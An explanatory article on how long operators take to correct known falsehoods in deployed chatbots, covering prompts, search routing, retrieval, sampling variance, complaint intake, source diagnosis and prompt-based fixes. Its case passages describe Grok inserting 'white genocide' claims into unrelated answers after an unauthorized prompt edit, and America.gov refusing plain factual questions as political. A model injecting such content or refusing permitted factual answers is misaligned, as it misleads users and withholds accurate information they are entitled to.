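# Time to correction for known falsehoods in deployed language models

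## How a deployed chatbot comes to repeat a known falsehood

Time to correction runs from when a chatbot's operator learns that the chatbot states something false to when users again get acceptable answers, as confirmed by a test. The operator is the company that runs the service, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. A newspaper can correct the sentence it printed, but a chatbot composes a new answer for every user. Several pieces of software contribute to that answer, and the operator often cannot tell at first which of them produced the error.

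The service is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The model's built-in knowledge is stored in its weights, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed until the operator trains or edits the model again. The model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text no longer reliably covers events. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May for Claude Opus 5.

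### One question on its way through the system

Marsh Lane Freight is an imaginary haulage firm. Its founder, Ann Reeve, ran it for twenty years and handed it over to Tom Osei last month. A user asks a chatbot who runs the company.

Before the question reaches the model, the operator's software puts a system prompt in front of it, with instructions that apply to every conversation. Most of the prompt concerns manners and limits, but some of it states facts. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, these events came after the model's training data, so it has no other source for them. Another line directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline instead of one that has permanently closed. Facts in the prompt can also become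 outdated. The 30 October version lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models, while the 9 November version lists Fable 5.2. If the operator of the imaginary chatbot had once written "Marsh Lane Freight, run by Ann Reeve" into its prompt, every conversation would now begin with an outdated fact.

Outsiders can inspect only part of this text. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published prompt, the reply described more instructions, including some on web search and citations, that the software adds depending on which features are on. A model's description of its own input is weaker evidence than a document from Anthropic.

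The system then either searches the web or answers without searching. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the service "may search the web automatically" when a question would benefit from current information. Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so operators leave the choice to automatic routing. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (CJR, 2026) points out that operators do not disclose how this routing works. If the router skips the search, the user probably gets the wrong name, Ann Reeve, even though a search would have found the right one. Routing can also change which model replies. Anthropic redirects some questions from its Fable models to Opus 5, so a user who picked Fable 5.1 may get an answer from a model whose knowledge ends a month earlier.

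If the system does search, it fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. This step, called retrieval, can fail in several ways. ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries, and a rewrite that drops the word "Freight" could return pages about a different Marsh Lane. The page it finds may be wrong. The copy of the page may also be old. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting in which some organisations' accounts search OpenAI's stored copies of web pages instead of the live web, so a correction that a publisher made this morning could be missing.

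The model then writes an answer from the text in its context and from its weights. It can get a fact wrong even when the right fact is stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts taken from Wikipedia. It checked whether each model could complete a fact when given the passage leading up to it, and whether the model could answer questions about the same fact, worded in different ways and asked from either direction. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without written-out reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. Models did much worse on obscure facts than on popular ones. This matters for corrections because the people and firms that complain about false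 statements are often obscure.

Finally, an output filter may block or rewrite the answer before the user sees it. If the filter substitutes a prepared text, it also passes on any mistake in that text. More often, the filter hides an error that the model continues to produce. To handle this case, *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026) requires anyone who reports an incident to state where in the system they observed it. The display can also mislead, for instance when a link to a respectable newspaper appears beside a sentence that the newspaper does not support. OpenAI warns users that citations can be incorrect and tells them to open the source.

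### Four kinds of falsehood

The wrong answer about Marsh Lane Freight could be wrong in different ways.

- An outdated fact was true once. The chatbot names Ann Reeve.
- A copied error comes from a source. A trade magazine printed "Tim Osei", and the chatbot repeats it.
- An invented claim has no source at all. The model has little or nothing on the firm and produces a plausible name.
- A confusion attaches a true statement to the wrong party. A court fined Marsh Lane Foods, and the chatbot reports that it fined Marsh Lane Freight.

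An operator cannot tell from the kind of falsehood where it entered. Ann Reeve's name could come from the weights, a stale system prompt or an old copy of a web page. But the kind does affect what a good correction looks like. If a fact is outdated, the operator can supply the current one. If a claim is invented, there may be no right answer, and the best result is for the chatbot to admit it does not know. Anthropic uses its prompt for Fable 5.1 to tell the model to do this when it has "no real basis" for a name or figure. A confusion needs more care, because the fine did happen and a crude correction could suppress the truth about Marsh Lane Foods.

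### Why the same question comes out right once and wrong the next time

A language model writes in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each candidate for the next token, and the software then samples one, drawing more or less at random in proportion to those probabilities. If "Osei" has a probability of 70% and "Reeve" 30%, about three users in ten will read the wrong name, even if nothing in the system changes between users. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that answers can vary even when the operator sets the system to always take the most likely token. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice that their stored memories are out of date, lists further causes, such as the way servers group requests into batches.

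In a live product, routing and retrieval add further variation. In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (*Ask Again*, 2026) put 200 questions that called for a list to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each question 50 times per service and country. Two answers to the same request named a different first item 32% of the time. Pairs of ChatGPT answers differed even when they used the same search query and cited the same sites. The 32% is not an error rate, since the researchers measured agreement and a list can have several good first items. They also could not tell from outside whether retrieval, the model, routing or an experiment by the operator caused a given change.

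The wording of a question also affects whether the answer is correct, probably more than random sampling does. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models answer carefully checked paraphrases of the same questions, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually moved by five percentage points or less, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that a new wording changed correctness more than a second sample of the old wording did, so repeating a single prompt will overestimate how reliable the system is for users who phrase the question differently. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, but the pattern persists. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five best models tested got 96 to 98% of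 elementary tasks right on a single try. When a task counted only if the model succeeded on all sixteen tries, four at each of four versions, the average fell to 85.8%. The tasks were puzzles and pictures, not facts about people or firms, so these figures show how large the gap can be but don't predict it for a given falsehood.

One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an operator has fixed anything. The error rate is more useful. To measure it, an evaluator takes a fixed set of $m$ questions that touch on the falsehood, including rewordings, and asks each one $k$ times. If $w$ of the answers contain the falsehood, the error rate is $w/(mk)$. "Corrected" then means that the rate on those questions has fallen to a level someone is prepared to defend. It seldom reaches zero. Small checks are easy to pass by luck: if the error rate is $p$ and each answer is an independent draw, the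 chance of seeing no error in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. For the freight company, with $p$ at 30%, five tries in a row will show no error about one time in six even if nothing has been fixed.

### The capture of Maduro, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Perplexity's answer rejected the premise of the question and attributed such claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

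The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. According to CJR, Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model cannot contain news from after its training, and said users should remember that these tools are likely to be out of date.

When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, the service searched the web this time and gave the correct answer. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was probably not the real limit. The Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent in deciding when to search. Perplexity's explanation supports a similar conclusion. Its spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. The Tow Center argues that this is a product defect, because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to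 search based on what the user asks, and a plain question about current events obviously calls for a search. It adds that users cannot see or control the signals that determine whether a search happens.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a different explanation for the changed answer in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. He tried the question a couple of hours after reading about Wired's result and inferred that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". If he is right, the Tow Center tested a system that OpenAI had already repaired. But neither account cites any record from inside OpenAI, and an unchanged system can also give a wrong answer and then a right one by chance, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI changed anything. The episode still shows that a chatbot can get past its cutoff without new weights.

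The Tow Center has the better case in the dispute over blame. Wired's description fits a model on its own, but people were using a product with a search tool. A training cutoff also doesn't force a model to deny later events. In its November prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model neither to confirm nor to deny later events that it cannot check. The instruction doesn't prove that the model behaves this way, but it does show that Anthropic treats flat denials as something an operator can try to prevent.

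### When a falsehood becomes known

Marcus's couple of hours and the Tow Center's two days are both the time between one person getting a wrong answer and another person getting a right one. Neither is a time to correction, because neither account includes when OpenAI learned of the error.

A falsehood is known once someone has told the operator about it in enough detail to reproduce it. In practice, the operator needs the wording of the question, the product and model, the date, the answer, and evidence of what is true. A message that the chatbot "lies about my company" is not detailed enough.

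Notification is the moment when this information reaches someone responsible at the operator. It is a fairer starting point for measuring time to correction than the first wrong answer, because nobody can begin to repair an error they have not heard about. Hardly anyone can date the first wrong answer, either. Gaikwad, whose text is one engineer's working draft and not an adopted standard, points out that dating it requires evidence from before the operator knew it would need any, and that operators commonly delete such logs too soon. Outdated facts add a further difficulty because the answer starts out correct, as the model's answer on Maduro was until the morning of the raid.

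Starting the clock only when a report gets through means that an operator isn't penalized for never looking for errors or for hiding its complaint form. Gaikwad partly remedies this by requiring every published interval to state how the operator learned of the error, so that readers can at least tell the operator's own monitoring from an outside complaint.

After notification, staff usually begin by confirming the report, asking the question again many times and in several wordings. They then locate the part of the system that produces the falsehood. They mitigate the problem with a quick measure, such as a filter, that reduces what users see of the falsehood, and then repair the cause. They test whether the error rate has fallen and whether other answers have got worse. Finally, they report the result to the person who complained and, if they choose or the law requires it, to the public.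 Real cases often depart from this sequence. An operator may add a filter before anyone has confirmed the error, and may close the case without learning the cause.

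## Taking in a report and finding the source of the error

Tom Osei reads in a chatbot's answer that Ann Reeve still runs Marsh Lane Freight, and he complains. Before anyone can choose a correction, the operator's staff have to receive his report, reproduce the answer, decide whether it is false, judge how much it matters, and pass it to a team that can act. The complaint can stall at any of these steps while the chatbot keeps giving the same answer.

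### Where a complaint arrives and what it should contain

The quickest channel is usually the feedback button beside the answer. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a user can report an error in an AI-written summary in Google's search results by clicking the thumbs-down icon, choosing "Report a problem" and adding details. Google automatically attaches the latest query and its search results, so even a careless report includes much of what an engineer needs to repeat the search.

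OpenAI has a separate channel for false statements about a person. Under its privacy policy, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, people can request "a correction or removal" of inaccurate output about themselves. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains only how to request removal. The person filling in the form doesn't need an account but must supply links to the chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. Osei could use this form for a false claim about himself. His firm probably could not use it for a false claim that it was fined, because the form covers personal information. The Munich complaint, described later under documented cases, also went to a web form.

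In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms and schemes for reporting flaws and incidents in AI systems. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Many of the programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws exclude misinformation. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, which might be through a website, another company's product or the API (the interface through which other software calls the model). Of these details, most of the forms collected only the model's name.

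Besides the basics (the exact question, product, model, date, answer and proof of what is true), a report that an engineer can act on quickly would contain:

- any earlier messages in the conversation, and any saved memories or custom instructions
- the time, the country, and the model's version if the product displays it
- whether search was on, and which sources appeared beside the answer
- a link to the conversation
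- the result of several repeats in fresh conversations, such as "7 out of 10", with at least one rewording.

A screenshot alone is poor evidence. When odd AI Overviews spread on social media in May 2024, Google's *AI Overviews* acknowledged real errors but also reported "a very large number of faked screenshots". A link or session identifier lets staff find the original conversation in the logs, and can also determine whether they are allowed to read it. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback.

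Long forms discourage people from reporting errors, so Longpre and colleagues made only six fields compulsory in the form they built. An operator can reduce the work by filling in the version, time and search setting from its own records. The person reporting the error then supplies only what the operator can't look up, above all the right answer.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much that part helps. They planted errors in good answers, such as a swapped name, and had models revise the answers with different amounts of simulated feedback. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% with no feedback, 89.7% when told only that something was wrong, 92.8% when told what the problem was and 95.6% when told how to fix it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 49.2%, 59.5%, 65.9% and 80.8%. The questions were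 mostly on coding, mathematics and logic, where a model can often find a mistake by thinking again. It can't work out who took over a haulage firm last month that way, so the right answer probably helps more in a complaint like Osei's.

However, many user complaints are not about false statements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted complaints from real conversations, and a model classified 47.9% of them as applying to everyone who asks the same question and the rest as matters of preference, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications.

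### Reproducing the error

Staff should first ask the question exactly as the user did, in the same product and with the same settings, and only then vary the wording. Even if 100 independent tries all give correct answers, the error rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, and tries under different conditions are even weaker evidence.

In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt. Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the reports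 from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. It has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses before the fixes. Anthropic credits the fixes to people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. These were faults in quality, not false statements about the world, which are easier to check because staff can ask the same question again. Still, the case is a good reason not to close a complaint merely because the answer looks fine on an employee's machine.

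Once staff have reproduced an error, they should test the operator's other models for it. During an earlier incident, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only five days before closing the case.

### Who decides that a statement is false

The operator makes the first decision on a report. OpenAI assesses accuracy from the material submitted with a request and warns that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Clear evidence, such as a court decision, weighs in favour of removal. OpenAI also considers the public interest, the person's role in public life and the age of the information, and no single factor is decisive. Someone who disagrees with the outcome can complain to a data protection authority.

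This approach works for Osei, who can send an extract from the company register, but it works badly for invented claims. If the chatbot made up a fraud conviction, Osei has no document showing that a court never convicted him. It would be fairer for the operator to look for any source that supports the conviction and treat the claim as unsupported if it finds none, since the operator published the statement and has the search tools.

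Some claims are disputed. Suppose Reeve goes to court to contest the handover to Osei. The operator shouldn't take a side on who runs the firm. The model should describe the dispute and attribute each claim, and staff measuring the error rate should count an answer as wrong if it states either side's position as settled fact. If a claim is unsettled because evidence is still coming in, staff can record what is known on a given date and set a date to look again.

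The operator also has a stake in the verdict, because a complaint it labels "disputed" never becomes a known falsehood and so doesn't count against its correction times. A written reason for each verdict, with the evidence and the date, would let an outsider check for bias. Complainants have interests too. For example, Marsh Lane Foods did receive a fine, but it might ask the operator to suppress mentions of it.

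Letting another model decide whether a report is right is risky. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of answers in which only the one revised with feedback had fixed a planted error. It preferred the fixed answer 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both answers, but only 54.6% of the time when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had written them. Models seem to have trouble recognising corrections that they could not have made themselves, so a person should read the evidence for facts about obscure people and firms.

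### Severity and assignment

Severity depends on how much harm a falsehood can do and how many people see it, and staff need to record these separately. Osei may lose a contract over an invented conviction that only a dozen people read, while a film's wrong release date may reach millions and hurt nobody. Cloud companies tend to rank incidents by the number of customers affected, which would put most falsehoods about individuals near the bottom of the queue.

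The best public evidence on what happens in that queue comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The paper analyses hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft recorded in its generative AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024, and compares them with incidents in its other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
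|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people, not monitors, found | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Mean time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

People's reports about the AI services were thus more reliable than the monitors', but they were harder to route. Of the incidents that people reported, staff reassigned 14.3% to another team, while 90.7% of those from monitors reached the right team at the first attempt. A monitor's ticket usually identifies the failing service, whereas a user can describe only the symptom. Staff often left low-severity incidents unresolved for long periods, so these took the longest to mitigate. A complaint about one haulage firm could wait a long time if staff rate it as low-severity.

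None of these figures measures how often chatbots state falsehoods or how quickly operators correct them. The closest category is "invalid inference", where the service returns a bad answer without any technical error. It made up 14.5% of a separate, smaller set of high-severity incidents. Malfunctioning content filters accounted for 3.8 percentage points of that, and the other 10.7 were poor responses of every kind, which can include gibberish from a faulty chip. A false sentence about one company would rarely have qualified as high severity. Microsoft also withheld the real durations, so nobody can convert 1.12 units into hours. Chen and colleagues note that users are often the ones who find invalid answers. This fits how the monitors work, because they track things like failure rates and response times, which look normal when a chatbot names the wrong person.

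A later Microsoft study is even less informative about falsehoods. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. Automatic systems detected about 74% of them, against 61.7% in the earlier study, but the later set contains only severe incidents, so the rise doesn't show that monitoring improved. About 60% were failures of the software that runs the model, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources. Only about five involved invalid outputs due to misconfiguration, and the examples are garbled text rather than false statements. Every incident in the set came with a server error code, which a fluent false answer normally doesn't produce, so an operator that relies on alarms based on these codes will learn of falsehoods only if users report them.

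### Locating the source

Chen and colleagues found that one symptom could have many causes, and that staff resolved incidents faster when they had a written troubleshooting guide. A guide for falsehoods can have staff ask the same questions repeatedly while changing one part of the system at a time.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues used a version of this method in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026). RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents. They had models answer from the documents alone, from the documents together with their own knowledge, and without documents. When asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without documents but wrongly answered "Bosnian" when it could combine documents with its own knowledge. Retrieval introduced this error, so retraining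 the model would have been wasted effort. The models tested are now old, so the paper's method is more useful than its failure rates.

For Marsh Lane Freight, suppose staff write five versions of Osei's question and ask each 20 times, giving 100 answers per setting. All the numbers here are invented.

In the live product, 59 answers name Reeve. The count is 95 with search off and 35 with search forced on, so the weights contain the old name, and search reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The three counts also give an estimate of how often the system searches. If it searches for a share $q$ of the questions, and the questions it skips are no harder than the others, then $35q + 95(1-q) = 59$, which gives $q = 0.6$. On that estimate, the router skips search for 40% of the questions, which the operator can check against its logs.

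Staff then remove the system prompt, and the counts barely change, so the prompt is not the source. An older snapshot with search off names Reeve 96 times, so a recent update did not cause the error, and a rollback, often a quick fix, would not correct it. Next they inspect the retrieved pages and find an old trade directory that lists Reeve. With search on and the directory removed, the count falls from 35 to 5. When they supply only the firm's own current page, it falls to 1, so the model can take the right answer from a page that contains it.

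Staff can use these figures to estimate the effect of each correction before making it. Removing the directory alone would leave $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 95 = 41$ wrong answers in 100. Making the system always search would leave 35. Changing the weights, usually the slowest option, would leave about 21 even if it worked perfectly, because the directory would still mislead the model when it searched. Removing the directory and making the system always search would leave only 5, so the complaint should go to the search team.

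Other results would have pointed elsewhere:

| Test | Result | Likely source | Correction to consider first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | Falsehood disappears | A retrieved page, or the model's reading of it | Retrieval |
| Search off | Falsehood remains | Weights or system prompt | Depends on the prompt test |
| Search forced on | Falsehood disappears | Router skipped the search | Routing rules |
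| System prompt removed | Falsehood disappears | A line in the prompt | Edit that line |
| Older snapshot | Falsehood disappears | A recent model update | Rollback while staff find the cause |
| Retrieved page removed | Falsehood disappears | That page | Exclude it, or ask its publisher to correct it |
| Only a correct page supplied | Falsehood remains | Weights override the page | Stronger instructions, then fine-tuning or editing |
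| Output filter bypassed | Falsehood disappears | The filter's prepared text | Edit that text |

With 100 answers per setting and an error rate near 35%, two settings have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The actual threshold is higher because answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other. Staff should also save the retrieved pages and reuse them, since a live search may return something different an hour later.

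Removing the whole system prompt also removes any instructions about when to search or admit ignorance, so taking out one line at a time is a more precise test. Anthropic did this in April 2026 and found that a line limiting the length of Claude's answers had lowered scores on one coding evaluation by 3%. It had not caught the problem in several weeks of testing before release. When a fact is outdated, the older snapshot will usually give the same answer as the current model, so it is more useful for a confusion that appeared after an update, such as the chatbot suddenly attributing Marsh Lane Foods' fine to Marsh Lane Freight.

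Outsiders can run part of the procedure. They can often switch search on or off, and they can usually query a model without the consumer product's system prompt by using the API. In the Claude Code case the API was unaffected, so all three faults were in the products built on top of it.

*InterpDetect* (2025) builds on a method that uses the model's internals to score how much its stored knowledge and the retrieved text each contribute to an answer. In a simpler test, from *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), operators ask the system a question after staff have verified that the document store doesn't contain the answer. If the system answers anyway, its answer didn't come from the documents and most likely came from the model's weights. The test suits a company's private store better than the open web, where nobody can verify that an answer is missing. It also exposes answers that are correct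 only because the model remembered them. An accuracy test would pass those answers today, but they could become false later, for example when the firm's leadership changes.

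## Correcting through the system prompt

The staff handling Tom Osei's complaint have traced the old name to the model's weights and to an outdated trade directory. Other teams will need some time to exclude the directory and change the search rules. Until then, staff can add a sentence to the system prompt that says who runs Marsh Lane Freight.

The model computes its next token from text that includes the system prompt, so a line connecting Tom Osei with Marsh Lane Freight makes "Osei" a much more likely answer when a user asks who runs the firm. The line doesn't change the weights, and if someone deletes it, the chatbot will probably name Ann Reeve again. The line is therefore a mitigation, which can bring about recovery because users get acceptable answers again. Reversion happens only when the operator can remove the line and the answers stay correct.

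### Who receives the correction

Staff can edit the system prompt without retraining the model, and every conversation that begins afterwards uses the new version. An edit released to everyone at once can reach all users of a product within minutes, but a review or staged release can extend that to hours.

The edit affects only that product, though. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, updates to the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps do not apply to the API. Businesses that use the API write their own prompts. If a freight broker has built an assistant on the same model, its customers will keep reading that Ann Reeve runs the firm until the broker adds a correction to its own prompt or the operator changes the weights. Each model within a product also has a separate prompt. Anthropic redirects some questions from its Fable models to Opus 5, so a correction in the Fable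 prompt alone would not reach some of the people who chose Fable.

### How to word it

Staff could write the correction in at least three ways:

- a denial: "Ann Reeve does not run Marsh Lane Freight."
- a positive statement: "Tom Osei runs Marsh Lane Freight."
- a search rule: "Search the web before stating who runs a company."

The denial rules out one wrong name and puts nothing in its place, so the model may invent another. The positive statement supplies the right name but will itself become false when Osei leaves. The search rule doesn't go out of date and helps other firms too, but it is only as good as the pages that the search returns. In the invented counts for Marsh Lane Freight, 35 of 100 answers still named Reeve when the system always searched. A better correction combines the positive statement with a date and a limited search rule:

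> As of 5 December 2026, Tom Osei runs Marsh Lane Freight. He took over from its founder, Ann Reeve, in November 2026, so older sources may still name her. Use this only when a user asks about the firm's leadership. If search is available, check for later changes.

The remark about older sources is there because the model may see the trade directory alongside this line and has to choose between them.

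Anthropic's notice about the export controls of June 2026 has much the same structure. The notice, in the July version of that prompt (Anthropic, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026), gives the dates and links to the company's statement. It instructs Claude to confirm the suspension and to look for newer information if it can search. The notice uses about 140 words to cover this one episode.

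The best-known correction of this kind concerned the US presidency. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both with a cutoff of January 2025, which state that Donald Trump won the November 2024 election and is the current president. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) explains that the model needed this correction because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020, and this knowledge, combined with its cutoff, led it to deny that he was president. Anthropic also gave the two models different search rules. Sonnet 4.5 was told to search without asking permission and to take special care with deaths, elections and appointments. Haiku 4.5 was told to give its latest information, warn that it might be old and suggest turning search on.

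The Sonnet 4.6 prompt of February 2026 and the Opus 4.7 prompt of April omit the line about Trump. Willison attributes the change in Opus to its later knowledge cutoff, January 2026. If the new model answered correctly without the line, the change was a reversion, made when the model was replaced and after the line had been in use for months.

Loose wording in a system prompt can introduce a new error. Anthropic's line about eating-disorder helplines, in use since at least February 2026, includes the explanation that "NEDA has been permanently disconnected". The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed its helpline in 2023 but still exists. A model that took the sentence literally could tell a user that the whole organisation had closed.

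### How many corrections a prompt can hold

The sample correction is about 65 tokens long, and the model has to process it with every request, even unrelated ones. The unofficial site claudekit lists a price of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5. At that price, the correction costs $0.00065 per request, or $65,000 a day for a service with 100 million requests. An operator's own costs are lower than its list price, and it can save more by reusing the computation for a prompt that has not changed. But 10,000 corrections of this length would total 650,000 tokens, about two thirds of the text that Fable 5 can take in at once, and would cost $6.50 per request at the list price. The system prompt therefore suits a few facts that many people ask about, which would rarely include facts about a haulage firm.

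Models also follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number of instructions grows. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified keywords. With 500 keywords, the best model followed 68% of the instructions, and models tended to favour those that came earlier in the list. Today's models probably do better. The task was also harder than using a list of facts, because every keyword applied to every report, whereas the line about Osei matters only when someone asks about his firm. Still, the Opus 5 prompt of July 2026 is already about 22,000 characters long, or roughly 5,500 tokens, and most of it is rules of conduct that the model must follow alongside any corrections.

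Long conversations weaken instructions too. Anthropic warns in its prompts for the 4.5 models that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", and the company's software can append a reminder to the user's message. The July 2026 prompt for Opus 5 still provides for that reminder. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured a related weakness. When models received a task in pieces over several turns instead of all at once, their performance fell by 39% on average, partly because they committed to an early guess and kept building on it. The study did not test system prompts, but it suggests that a chatbot that names Ann Reeve early in a conversation may stick with her later. Staff should therefore test a correction deep into a conversation as well as at the start.

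### When the correction spreads too far

A model reads the whole prompt whatever the user asks, so a correction can appear in answers where nobody wants it. This is worst when the falsehood is an invented fraud conviction. If the operator adds "Tom Osei has no conviction for fraud", the chatbot might tell someone who asks for the firm's phone number that its director has no fraud conviction. Anthropic told Claude to mention its election facts only when relevant. Willison quotes a similar condition from OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in its programming tool, Codex, which forbid talk of goblins, gremlins and pigeons unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

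A change to a system prompt can affect answers to unrelated questions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X when users asked about other subjects, such as baseball. xAI announced the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change was not an attempt to correct a falsehood, but a correction made through the system prompt could spread to unrelated answers in the same way if its scope were poorly limited.

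A correction can also be too broad. For example, the line "Marsh Lane did not receive a fine" would probably lead the model to deny the real fine against Marsh Lane Foods.

### America.gov, September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about the US government. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the White House's National Design Studio built it and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer from about 29,000 government websites.

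That morning the chatbot contradicted several of the president's false claims. When Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked about grocery prices, it answered that they had not fallen sharply since January 2025. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the replies began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot now declined a question about the 2020 election as political, and did the same when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted. By the afternoon it also refused Legum's grocery question, but by the evening it was answering such questions again.

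The next morning the refusals were back, at least for some people. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that at about 9:15 she could not get an answer to that question, nor could she get one about Barack Obama's birthplace, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Joe Biden had won. *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale found the chatbot no longer answered questions about the election or inflation. But *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it corrected Trump's inflation claim the same day. Lotz was getting answers again when Axios published her article that afternoon.

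Nobody outside the government knows what caused these changes. Fortune and Raw Story ran headlines that blamed the White House or said someone had "reprogrammed" the chatbot, but their articles contain no evidence of a particular edit. The White House told reporters only that the site would "continue to be updated", and the GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about its guardrails. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested innocent explanations to Lotz. A question may be so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that the outcome varies by chance, Gemini and Grok may treat it differently, or the site may be reusing stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours.

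Stored answers could explain why two people saw different replies at the same moment, but not why refusals began, because the system must produce a refusal before it can store one. Chance is also a poor explanation, since the system refused questions about groceries, impeachment and the election within hours of giving plain answers that morning. The most likely cause seems to be a change to the prompt or to a filter, perhaps one that staff made and reversed more than once. But no reporter asked a fixed set of questions many times at regular intervals, so the news reports are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number.

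Whatever the cause, the chatbot temporarily stopped giving accurate answers based on official records. An operator that can correct Ann Reeve's name in an hour can withdraw a correct answer just as quickly, and if it publishes nothing, outsiders will struggle to tell an edit from random variation. The error rate would not show the loss, because a refusal contains no falsehood and the rate could be zero before and after the change. An evaluator would also have to measure the share of answers that state the right fact.

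### Published prompts

xAI responded to the May 2025 incident by promising to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could review every change. It also promised tighter internal review and round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers. Anthropic already published its prompts for the Claude apps, and its archive goes back to July 2024. Willison called it the only major lab to do so in April 2026, a description that leaves out xAI's promise.

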